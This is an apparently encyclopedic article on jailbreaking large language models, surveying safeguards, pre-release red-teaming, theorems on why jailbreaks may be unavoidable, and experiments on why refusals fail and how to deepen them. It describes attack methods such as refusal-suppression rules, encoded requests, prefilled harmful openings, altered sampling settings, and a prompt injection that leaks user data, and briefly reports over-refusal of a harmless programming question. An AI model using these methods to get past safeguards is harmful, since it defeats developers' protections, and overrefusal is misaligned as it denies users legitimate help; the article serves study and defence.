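# Jailbreaking of large language models, the social harm of their output, and testing before release

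## What jailbreaking is and the argument for testing before release

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's computers. This training, along with any other measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, is called a safeguard. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The user words a request unusually, and the model answers it when it would have refused the same request put plainly.

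Jailbreaks matter to a dispute about how companies should release AI. Many researchers believe that harmful output is easy to get, that it damages society, and that developers should therefore have testers attack each model before release. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and train the model to predict each next fragment. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine its output), so that the actual continuation becomes more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens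 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about chemistry, law and software, and it will continue a question about poisons as readily as one about bread.

Developers often try to filter dangerous material out of their training data. But the datasets are too large to check carefully, filters make mistakes, and the same virology paper can help one person plan an attack and another design a vaccine. Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering works better on a broad field of knowledge than on one narrow behaviour. So after pretraining, a general-purpose model usually has some knowledge that its developer would not give to everyone.

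Safety training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a response that declines is called a refusal. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe a common method in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. People talked with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used those choices to train a second model that scores replies, giving harmful ones low scores. They then trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards, to produce replies that score well. With enough of this training, the chatbot becomes likely to refuse requests similar to those that drew harmful replies.

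In this procedure, the model picks up a tendency from examples rather than being given a written rule, and the tendency may not carry over to requests that look different from those examples. Bengio and colleagues note, for instance, that chatbots are more likely to do harmful things in languages that were rare in their training data. The knowledge from pretraining also stays in the parameters. Researchers have tried to remove it with further training called "unlearning", but current methods often fail under pressure and can damage other abilities.

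An easy way to make a model harmless is to have it refuse everything. Ganguli and colleagues encountered this problem and trained their scoring model to reward helpfulness as well. A milder form of the problem remains in over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a process on a computer and is refused because of the verb.

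### The safeguards around the model

People usually use a model as part of a product, in which the developer has surrounded it with other software, some of it for safety. The most important piece is usually a safety classifier, a separate and generally smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has several classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when one of them catches a request for help with a cyberattack, the user gets a notice and a less capable model takes over from Fable 5.

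A classifier has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look much like them. For example, people who defend a program search it for flaws every day, and an attacker does the same as a first step to breaking in. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands, from ransomware to ordinary debugging, with two bands of "dual use" work in between that helps both attackers and defenders. The company sets the classifier to block many requests that are probably innocent so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Developers can later change what a classifier blocks. For biology, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier and then rewrote the written rules behind it to let harmless uses through.

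Account monitoring works more slowly because the developer looks for signs of misuse in what people have already asked. The developer can then cut off users who seem to be misusing the model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. Some misuse is still hard to spot, because a person can split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. Developers can also restrict who gets a model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

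None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers combine them in layers, all of which an attacker must get past. Engineers call this defence in depth. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, one attack in a thousand would get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But real layers miss some of the same attacks, because wording that misleads a model may also mislead a classifier trained on similar text. The true figure would therefore lie between one in a thousand and one in ten, a range wide enough to make a large difference to the product's safety.

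### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak works through the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Lin and colleagues add that it usually happens while people are using the finished model, and that it aims to produce output that breaks the developer's safety rules. An attack that makes a model mislabel a picture is not a jailbreak, and neither are three other problems that news reports and even research papers sometimes call jailbreaks.

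In a prompt injection, the attacker is typically a third party. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page in which the page's author has hidden instructions. Because the assistant receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, it may follow the hidden instructions and send the user's private data to an address the author controls. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's rules. The two can overlap, since hidden instructions may also have to get past the assistant's refusal. Limiting what an assistant can read and do helps a good deal against prompt injection but very little against a jailbreak by a user who just wants an answer.

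Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a person can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing, without needing a cleverly worded prompt. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can do almost nothing about copies that people have already downloaded. Evidence that developers can fix jailbreaks in closed models is therefore weak evidence that they can fix them in open-weight models.

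Other harmful answers involve no attacker. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, found that a chatbot gave offensive replies to innocent questions. Bengio and colleagues class such failures as malfunctions, separate from malicious use, in which someone sets out to cause harm. Testers will find malfunctions by asking large numbers of ordinary questions, but they may find a jailbreak only if someone skilled looks for it.

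### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and it thinks someone will probably find universal ones too. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce.

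A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm tends to take several steps. An intruder, for example, has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move through the network and avoid detection. A broad jailbreak is more likely to get help with all of these steps than one that works only for the first, which leaves the intruder to manage the rest.

A jailbreak can succeed without producing anything dangerous. A developer may set its classifiers to block harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, so a prompt that gets past them may obtain only harmless output. Anthropic said this was true of every Fable 5 jailbreak it knew of by the end of June 2026, including the one behind the government order that led it to withdraw the model that month. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but such jailbreaks are possible, so the fact that someone jailbroke a model is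 a poor measure of danger without knowing what the model produced.

### The argument and its three premises

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find and fix its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats, and describes its later spread to cybersecurity and airport security.

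Perez and colleagues argued in 2022 for testing language models before release. They began with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016 after hostile users exploited a weakness the company had overlooked, and wrote that it was "crucial to discover and fix these failures before deployment". They concluded that a red team's most important advantage may be that it can act before its adversaries do. Later that year, Ganguli and colleagues defined red teaming as probing a model for harmful output and then updating the model to avoid it.

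*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) pointed out that developers often do not know beforehand which failures to look for, so testers first have to explore what a model produces and decide what would count as harmful in the setting where people will use it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) listed many weaknesses that outside researchers had found only after release, including one from a 2023 study that changed models' text-generation settings. It called for independent testers to look for such weaknesses before they spread.

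Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Jailbreaks make harmful output cheap to obtain.
2. That output causes social harm that would not otherwise happen.
3. Red-teaming before release finds the weaknesses in time, and developers can fix them.

If all three hold, and testing and fixing cost less than the harm they prevent, developers should have their models attacked before release.

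The argument depends more on the second premise now than it did in 2022. Much of the concern in the early papers was about text that does damage by itself, such as insults or leaked phone numbers. A chatbot that abuses its user harms that user regardless of what else is on the internet. Much of the debate has since moved to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where an answer hurts no one until a person acts on it, and that person may have been able to learn the same thing elsewhere.

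Evidence on the first premise comes from studying models and the people who attack them. A mathematical proof might establish that some jailbreak always exists, but not that finding it takes little time or money, since the search could take a team of experts six months. Experiments can explain why refusals fail, and benchmarks can measure how often they fail. The most direct evidence is how many hours and how much money skilled attackers spend. The quality of the answer also matters, because a jailbroken model may still give useless instructions.

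Such tests cannot show whether the second premise is true, however high the success rates. That depends on uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with a model's help than with the other means they have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming, as the company does, that no other tool could find it. The same answer would not help an attacker today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Researchers measure uplift by running trials in which some people have a model and others have, say, only an internet search. The other main source of evidence is records of real misuse, which show what people attempted but seldom what they would have managed without AI.

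To assess the third premise, it is useful to compare what testers found before a release with what outsiders found afterwards. One also has to know whether the repairs held against new variants and how many harmless requests they blocked. Perez and colleagues recognized from the start that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a red team must defend against every possible attack. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, because developers need specific examples of an attack before they can train against it, and attackers then look for others.

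The first and third premises are in some tension. Jailbreaks that are easy to find make testing look urgent, and testers should find plenty of them too. But if new ones stay easy to find however many the developer repairs, the next attacker is about as well off as the last. Testing before release helps most where the supply of jailbreaks can run low, or where each repair makes the next jailbreak harder to find.

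## Mathematical arguments about whether jailbreaks can be prevented

Since 2023, several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that no developer can make a model fully safe from jailbreaks. Their theorems are about simplified versions of a chatbot and its safeguards, so how far the results apply to real products depends on how well each simplification matches them.

### Why making a behaviour rare may not be enough

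*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before a prompt, the bad component has a small share of the mixture, called its prior weight, α. Safety training reduces α. A prompt then changes the shares. Text that the bad component is more likely to produce than the good one is evidence for the bad component and increases its share.

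Suppose α is 0.001, so the odds on the bad component are 1 to 999. Suppose also that each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds. After ten sentences the odds are 1,024 to 999, and the bad component has about half the weight in the mixture.

| Sentences in the prompt | Bad component's share, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Bad component's share, starting at 1 in 1,000,000 |
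|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.2% |

If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only ten more sentences. If α were exactly zero, repeated doubling would not raise it.

The theorem generalises this arithmetic. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the bad component's average score is at most a negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that each further sentence drawn from the bad component adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds. Then, for any small ε, some prompt of about (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. In the example, β is log 2, or 0.69, and the formula gives about 15 sentences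 when ε is 0.1.

Some common precautions lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't make the attack impossible. If the developer puts standing instructions before every conversation, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system writes n answers and shows only the best behaved, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences. The attacker also has to write more after the model refuses, because each refusal is evidence for the good component that the attacker must outweigh.

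Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to misbehave and used that as a stand-in. About three sentences of text written by the copy were enough to make the safety-trained model misbehave, roughly as their formula predicted. The behaviours were mild, such as being disagreeable. They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the model before safety training. They conjecture that this holds generally, which would mean that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring back with a prompt.

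The assumption about β is the most doubtful one. Ten sentences double the odds ten times only if each adds as much evidence as the first, but after the same nine sentences, the two components may produce similar continuations. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the required prompt length grows differently if β shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Their guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence, whereas useful instructions for an attack may run to several pages.

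### What training leaves in the model

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They split a prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. In their framework, the concept determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes how likely each one is. The attacker keeps the concept and rewords the query. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible.

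They count a model as jailbroken once the combined probability of its harmful answers reaches a threshold p. They argue for a very low threshold because an attacker can keep asking and needs about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer, or about a thousand at p = 0.001.

Su and colleagues' theorem puts the attacker's chance of finding a jailbreak at no less than 1 − s × (1 − Φ). Φ, a number between 0 and 1, rises when rewording can shift the model's answers further and when there are more harmful answers relative to safe ones. s measures how tightly training has concentrated the model in a region so safe that rewording cannot get it out. If Φ is 0.99 and s is 1, the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time. With the same Φ, the guaranteed minimum drops to 50% when s is 50 and disappears when s is 100. The theorem is headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but a developer whose training made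 s large enough would escape it. It would be hard to find out whether any developer has, because s describes a whole distribution of models that training might have produced.

Su and colleagues used their analysis to propose a change to safety training. To keep a model useful, standard safety training penalises it for drifting far from its earlier version, and they argue that on harmful requests this penalty preserves the harmful answers too. They changed the penalty so that, on those requests, it held the model close to the earlier version's answers to a safer prompt. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained an answer judged harmful. Averaged over eleven methods, including simply asking, the rate fell modestly, from 42% to 37% on one standard set of requests and from 28% to 21% on another.

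*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives the principle behind both theorems in its simplest form. It calls training "support-preserving" if every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Training that only multiplies probabilities by positive numbers is support-preserving, so any harmful answer that had some probability before training still has some afterwards.

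This is true but establishes very little, because the usual last step of a language model gives every possible next fragment a probability above zero. Even an untrained model would therefore produce correct instructions for a nerve agent by chance if sampled enough times. A developer needs to know how small the probability is and how far a prompt can raise it. The mixture theorem at least addresses the prompt's effect.

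### Filters weaker than the model

A developer could accept that the model will answer some harmful requests and try to block those requests with a filter, such as a safety classifier. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can block harmful requests for every possible model. The speed condition is realistic because a large filter would be slow and expensive.

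The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of time to open. In the best-known version, opening the puzzle means squaring a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

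The attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle, in a form that looks like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random digits to choose its words. The attacker gives it the puzzle instead, and it produces an ordinary-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues define a model that works backwards from the prompt to the digits, opens the puzzle and answers the request inside. A filter without time to open the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it has to pass both or block both.

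However, Ball and colleagues designed this model to be vulnerable, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, a co-author of the paper, states the limits more clearly. The theorem does not show that a particular honestly trained model can be jailbroken. It also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although such a filter would be expensive and would also have to be made safe.

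In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the later conference version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the construction by arguing that anyone who filters a model without seeing inside it needs a filter that works whatever is inside, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a regulator that wants to guarantee the safety of models it cannot inspect. It has less force against a developer, which only has to protect its own model and can examine its parameters.

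The 2026 version adds a small experiment on two real filters, using 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that they had to be decoded, it let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the disguise. Google's ShieldGemma let 79% of the undisguised prompts through, and the disguises made less difference. The gap between what a model and its filter can decode therefore exists, at least for small filters, though these rates do not measure how dangerous the answers were.

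Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about filters that check the model's answers. It holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, but only where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorem is thus a poor guide to requests for, say, a known poison, where an expert could recognise a dangerous answer on sight.

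Dutt and colleagues studied filters that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. They argue, with sketches of proofs, that for any fixed limit some harmful output will get through, though the amount may be tiny. Suppose one in ten of the model's answers is harmful, and a filter detects harm perfectly but must pick one of four independent answers. It has to pass a harmful answer only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 10,000 prompts. If it can send a stock refusal instead, it never has to pass a harmful answer. For the minimum amount of harmful output to be larger, harm must be hard for the filter to detect, and Dutt and colleagues construct such cases in their more substantial theorems.

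Dutt and colleagues also report finding such a floor in practice. With a 120-billion-parameter model and their simplest filter, the share of harmful answers fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. But for every model and filter in their main results table, the share was still falling between 16 and 64 queries, so the experiment does not establish where it would stop. They judged harm by keywords, a method that can misclassify a harmless explanation of a cyberattack as dangerous. They say they do not claim that safe systems are impossible.

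### The cryptographic assumptions

Some of these theorems depend on conjectures about which problems are hard for computers. Ball and colleagues' main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. In their 2025 paper, the variants where the attacker and the model cooperate require either public-key encryption or one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. One of Dutt and colleagues' theorems also requires one-way functions. As *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* notes, whether one-way functions exist is an open question. The theorems of Wolf and colleagues and of Su and colleagues don't depend on such conjectures.

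In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about computational hardness. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula takes exponential time in the worst case.

None of the jailbreak theorems assumed the hypothesis, and its refutation does not contradict the conjectures they did assume. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had given conditions under which the hypothesis would imply that one-way functions exist, and that result can no longer be used to show that they do. But an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still far slower than polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the input's length. Ordinary one-way functions could therefore still exist, since they require only that no algorithm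 can reverse them in polynomial time.

The new algorithm is no practical threat to encryption either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Cryptographers have also proposed time-lock puzzles based on other problems, which could be used if someone found a fast way to do the repeated squaring.

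### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

A safeguard can fail because its developer defined harm badly or because the safeguard does not enforce the definition. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, separated these failures by using an indisputable definition, in which an output was unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". They then tried to stop three small open-weight models from ever writing the word.

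On test questions likely to elicit the word, the three original models avoided it 11% to 15% of the time. After the better of two training methods, all three avoided it every time. Kim and colleagues then attacked the trained models with strings of text computed from the models' own parameters, and the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on examples of these strings fully protected the models against new strings of the same sort. But when the researchers computed fresh strings against the retrained models, they again avoided the word less than 9% of the time. These strings were harder to find, and for one model the search took more than four times as many steps as before.

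They also tried three defences that examine or alter the prompt. Each could work perfectly against ordinary questions, but its success rate fell to between 0% and 38% against an attacker who knew about it. The only reliable method was to check the finished output and block it if it contained the word.

This experiment proves nothing about all possible defences, and it gave the attackers full access to the models' parameters, which users of a closed product do not have. Still, the vagueness of "harm" is unlikely to explain these failures, because the experiment involved no such vagueness. The result also fits Ball and colleagues' remark that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

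Harm is much harder to define than the presence of a word. A chatbot that wrote "purple" in code would have satisfied Kim and colleagues' rule, but bomb instructions are as dangerous in code as in plain English. Definitions can also be too broad. When Kim and colleagues filtered outputs with a classifier that researchers use to judge harmful answers, it rejected 64% of one model's answers to a set of harmless reading-comprehension questions, so enforcing that definition perfectly would have made the product nearly useless.

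### Existence, cost and the chance of being caught

None of these proofs gives an estimate of how hard a jailbreak is to find or how often people will find one. The prompt in Wolf and colleagues' proof, for example, comes from a component that attackers cannot access in a closed model, so they have to find a prompt some other way.

The theorems also leave out what a company does after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. Without bans, a patient attacker is certain to succeed eventually. With them, the chance of success before a ban is about 17%, so the attacker would need six accounts on average. That is a small obstacle if accounts are free, but it may deter most people if each account requires a verified identity. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has no account to lose and can keep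 trying indefinitely.

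## Experiments that explain why refusals fail

Soon after ChatGPT's release, people were sharing plain-English prompts on social media that got past its safety training. A proof that some jailbreak exists does not explain why these prompts worked. Researchers have looked for the reason by changing prompts one feature at a time and, in open-weight models, by measuring and altering the model's internal computations. They have found several weaknesses and proposed a fix for most of them.

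### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that many jailbreaks work by setting these goals against each other, a weakness they called competing objectives. For example, a prompt can include a harmless-looking instruction about the answer's wording that is hard to follow while refusing. A model that follows the instruction has begun to comply with the harmful request, and in its training data, text that starts this way seldom turns into a refusal.

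Wei and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' red-teaming. When they put the requests plainly, GPT-4 answered one and Claude none. When they added rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 answered eight and Claude five. As a control, they reversed the rules to encourage that wording, and neither model answered any requests. The content of the rules therefore mattered, not just the extra text.

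A larger model would have the same problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train it to do. Wei and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, a penalty that Su and colleagues later modified. Wei and colleagues suggest that removing the conflict completely may require teaching models human values from pretraining onwards.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the conflict at a later stage. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training makes a model depend too much on how innocent a request sounds. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

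Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the answer instead. One model rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1, another rates its safety on the same scale, and the reward is helpfulness times safety. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the safety rules gets 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and general advice without dangerous detail 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives as much help as the rules allow.

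To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, which differed only in that one had safe-completion training and the other had refusal training. It gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Outside reviewers also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

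Its failures were also milder. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, showed the same pattern on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of its unsafe answers, 15% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's, although the two models differ in many ways besides safety training. Yuan and colleagues took their main test prompts from ordinary use, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who keep rewording a request until it works.

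### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. The chatbots that misbehave more often in rare languages are probably an example.

Wei and colleagues showed that a model's greater ability can create a weakness that a smaller model does not have. When they wrote requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoded text.

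Prompts that exploited both weaknesses at once succeeded much more often. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and another succeeded on 84% with Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model. The researchers then tried their three best methods on 317 new requests, and at least one worked on 96% of them with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. They labelled the answers by hand, but only for whether the model addressed the request, not for accuracy.

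Claude's results also show that training against one kind of attack can help very little. Anthropic had apparently taught Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and all the role-play attacks failed. But the model also refused a harmless request under the same role-play, and it remained vulnerable to the other methods. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. One familiar technique worked in one of seven categories of harm, while combinations of techniques worked in up to five.

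### Consistency training

If a model refuses a plainly worded request, that refusal can be used to train it to refuse the same request in disguise. This method, called consistency training, teaches the model to respond to both versions in the same way. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two forms of it on models that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, they trained the model to answer the disguised request as it had answered the plain one. In the other, they trained its internal activity to match across the two prompts. Both made Gemini less susceptible, and matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks.

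Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed where the training answers come from. The model being trained writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, a word or piece of a word. For each token, the training signal is

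log(probability under the model in training) − log(probability under the frozen copy).

Suppose the model in training opens a harmful answer with a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5, and the frozen copy, which would have refused, gives that token a probability of 0.001. The log probabilities differ by log 500, or about 6.2, so training pushes the model strongly away from that opening. When both give a token the same probability, the difference is zero and nothing changes. The training signal therefore depends on the mistakes the model is currently making, whereas a recorded answer stays the same throughout training.

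Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Existing jailbreaks succeeded on 32% to 38% of the test requests before training and on 0% or 1% afterwards. The older method, with recorded answers, did almost as well here, at 0% to 4%.

The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended one, rewarding it whenever it obtained a harmful answer. These attackers succeeded 97% of the time on average against undefended models. They succeeded about 5% of the time against the older method and close to 0% against the new one. The older method also reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability.

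This is a stronger test than replaying old jailbreaks, because each attacker could adapt to the defence, as Kim and colleagues did. But Han and colleagues used a small attacker with a fixed amount of training, and someone with more resources might do better. The method also cannot teach a refusal that the original model lacks, since the frozen copy has to refuse the plain request.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

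Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied what safety training changes in two open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Given 330 harmful requests, each model began more than 96% of its answers with the same one or two stock refusal phrases.

The researchers took the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and started its answers with a refusal phrase. Its share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The share for Gemma's base version fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. Even a base model has learned that people who begin by declining usually go on declining, so safety training could achieve most of its apparent effect by making a model likely to open with a refusal phrase.

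To check whether it had, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version along the length of a harmful answer. At each position they gave both models the same request and the same answer so far, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the trained model's probability for token w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose there are only two ways to go on, refusing and complying. If the trained model gives refusal 99% and the base model gives it 1%, D is about 4.5. If both give it 1%, D is zero. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have done.

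Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment and trace it to the training examples. People who write example answers do not start giving bomb instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument, in which standard safety training has little effect late in an answer because earlier tokens make later ones so predictable.

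A shallow refusal should fail once the answer gets past its opening, and Llama 2's often did. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

The same weakness explains a finding that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and separate software picks one according to settings that the operator can change. Some settings nearly always pick the likeliest token, and others pick unlikely ones more often. Huang and colleagues changed only these settings, not the prompt, and found that open-weight models stopped refusing many harmful requests. If a refusal depends on its first word, picking a different word can be enough to prevent it, especially when the attacker samples many answers. They called for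 more thorough red-teaming before developers release such models. That advice is reasonable here, because testers could find the weakness with little effort but would miss it if they tested only at the default settings.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by writing 256 of the missing examples, in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. They then trained Llama 2 further on these examples together with ordinary requests.

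| Attack on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42% | 3% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57% | 5% |
| Computed string added, Qi and colleagues' requests | 37% | 18% |
| Computed string added, another standard set | 66% | 19% |
| Sampling settings changed, Qi and colleagues' requests | 55% | 11% |
| Sampling settings changed, Huang and colleagues' requests | 84% | 1% |

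The model lost little usefulness. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the repair. The repair worked best against the weakness it was designed to fix, but nearly a fifth of requests with a computed string still succeeded, perhaps because such strings do more than change the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation by retraining the safety-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. The model's probabilities for the first few tokens changed most, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six updates. In a separate run, they kept the first five tokens' probabilities close to their original values, and the share reached only 5%. A company that lets customers retrain a closed model could impose this restriction, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model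 can leave it out.

Later work has used other methods to deepen safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced the training material in stages and measured how much less likely harmful tokens were than in the untrained model, between the 20th and 100th positions. The average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. If these are natural logarithms, a typical harmful token went from about 27 times less likely to about 8,000 times less likely. *ShallowDefend* (2026) makes the model assess the request before it commits to an answer, which moves the main effect of training from the opening phrase to that assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally introduce a reply into the middle of an answer, without changing the model's parameters. The model's internal activity at those markers is very different for harmful and harmless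 text, so the system can halt a harmful answer there.

### A direction for refusal

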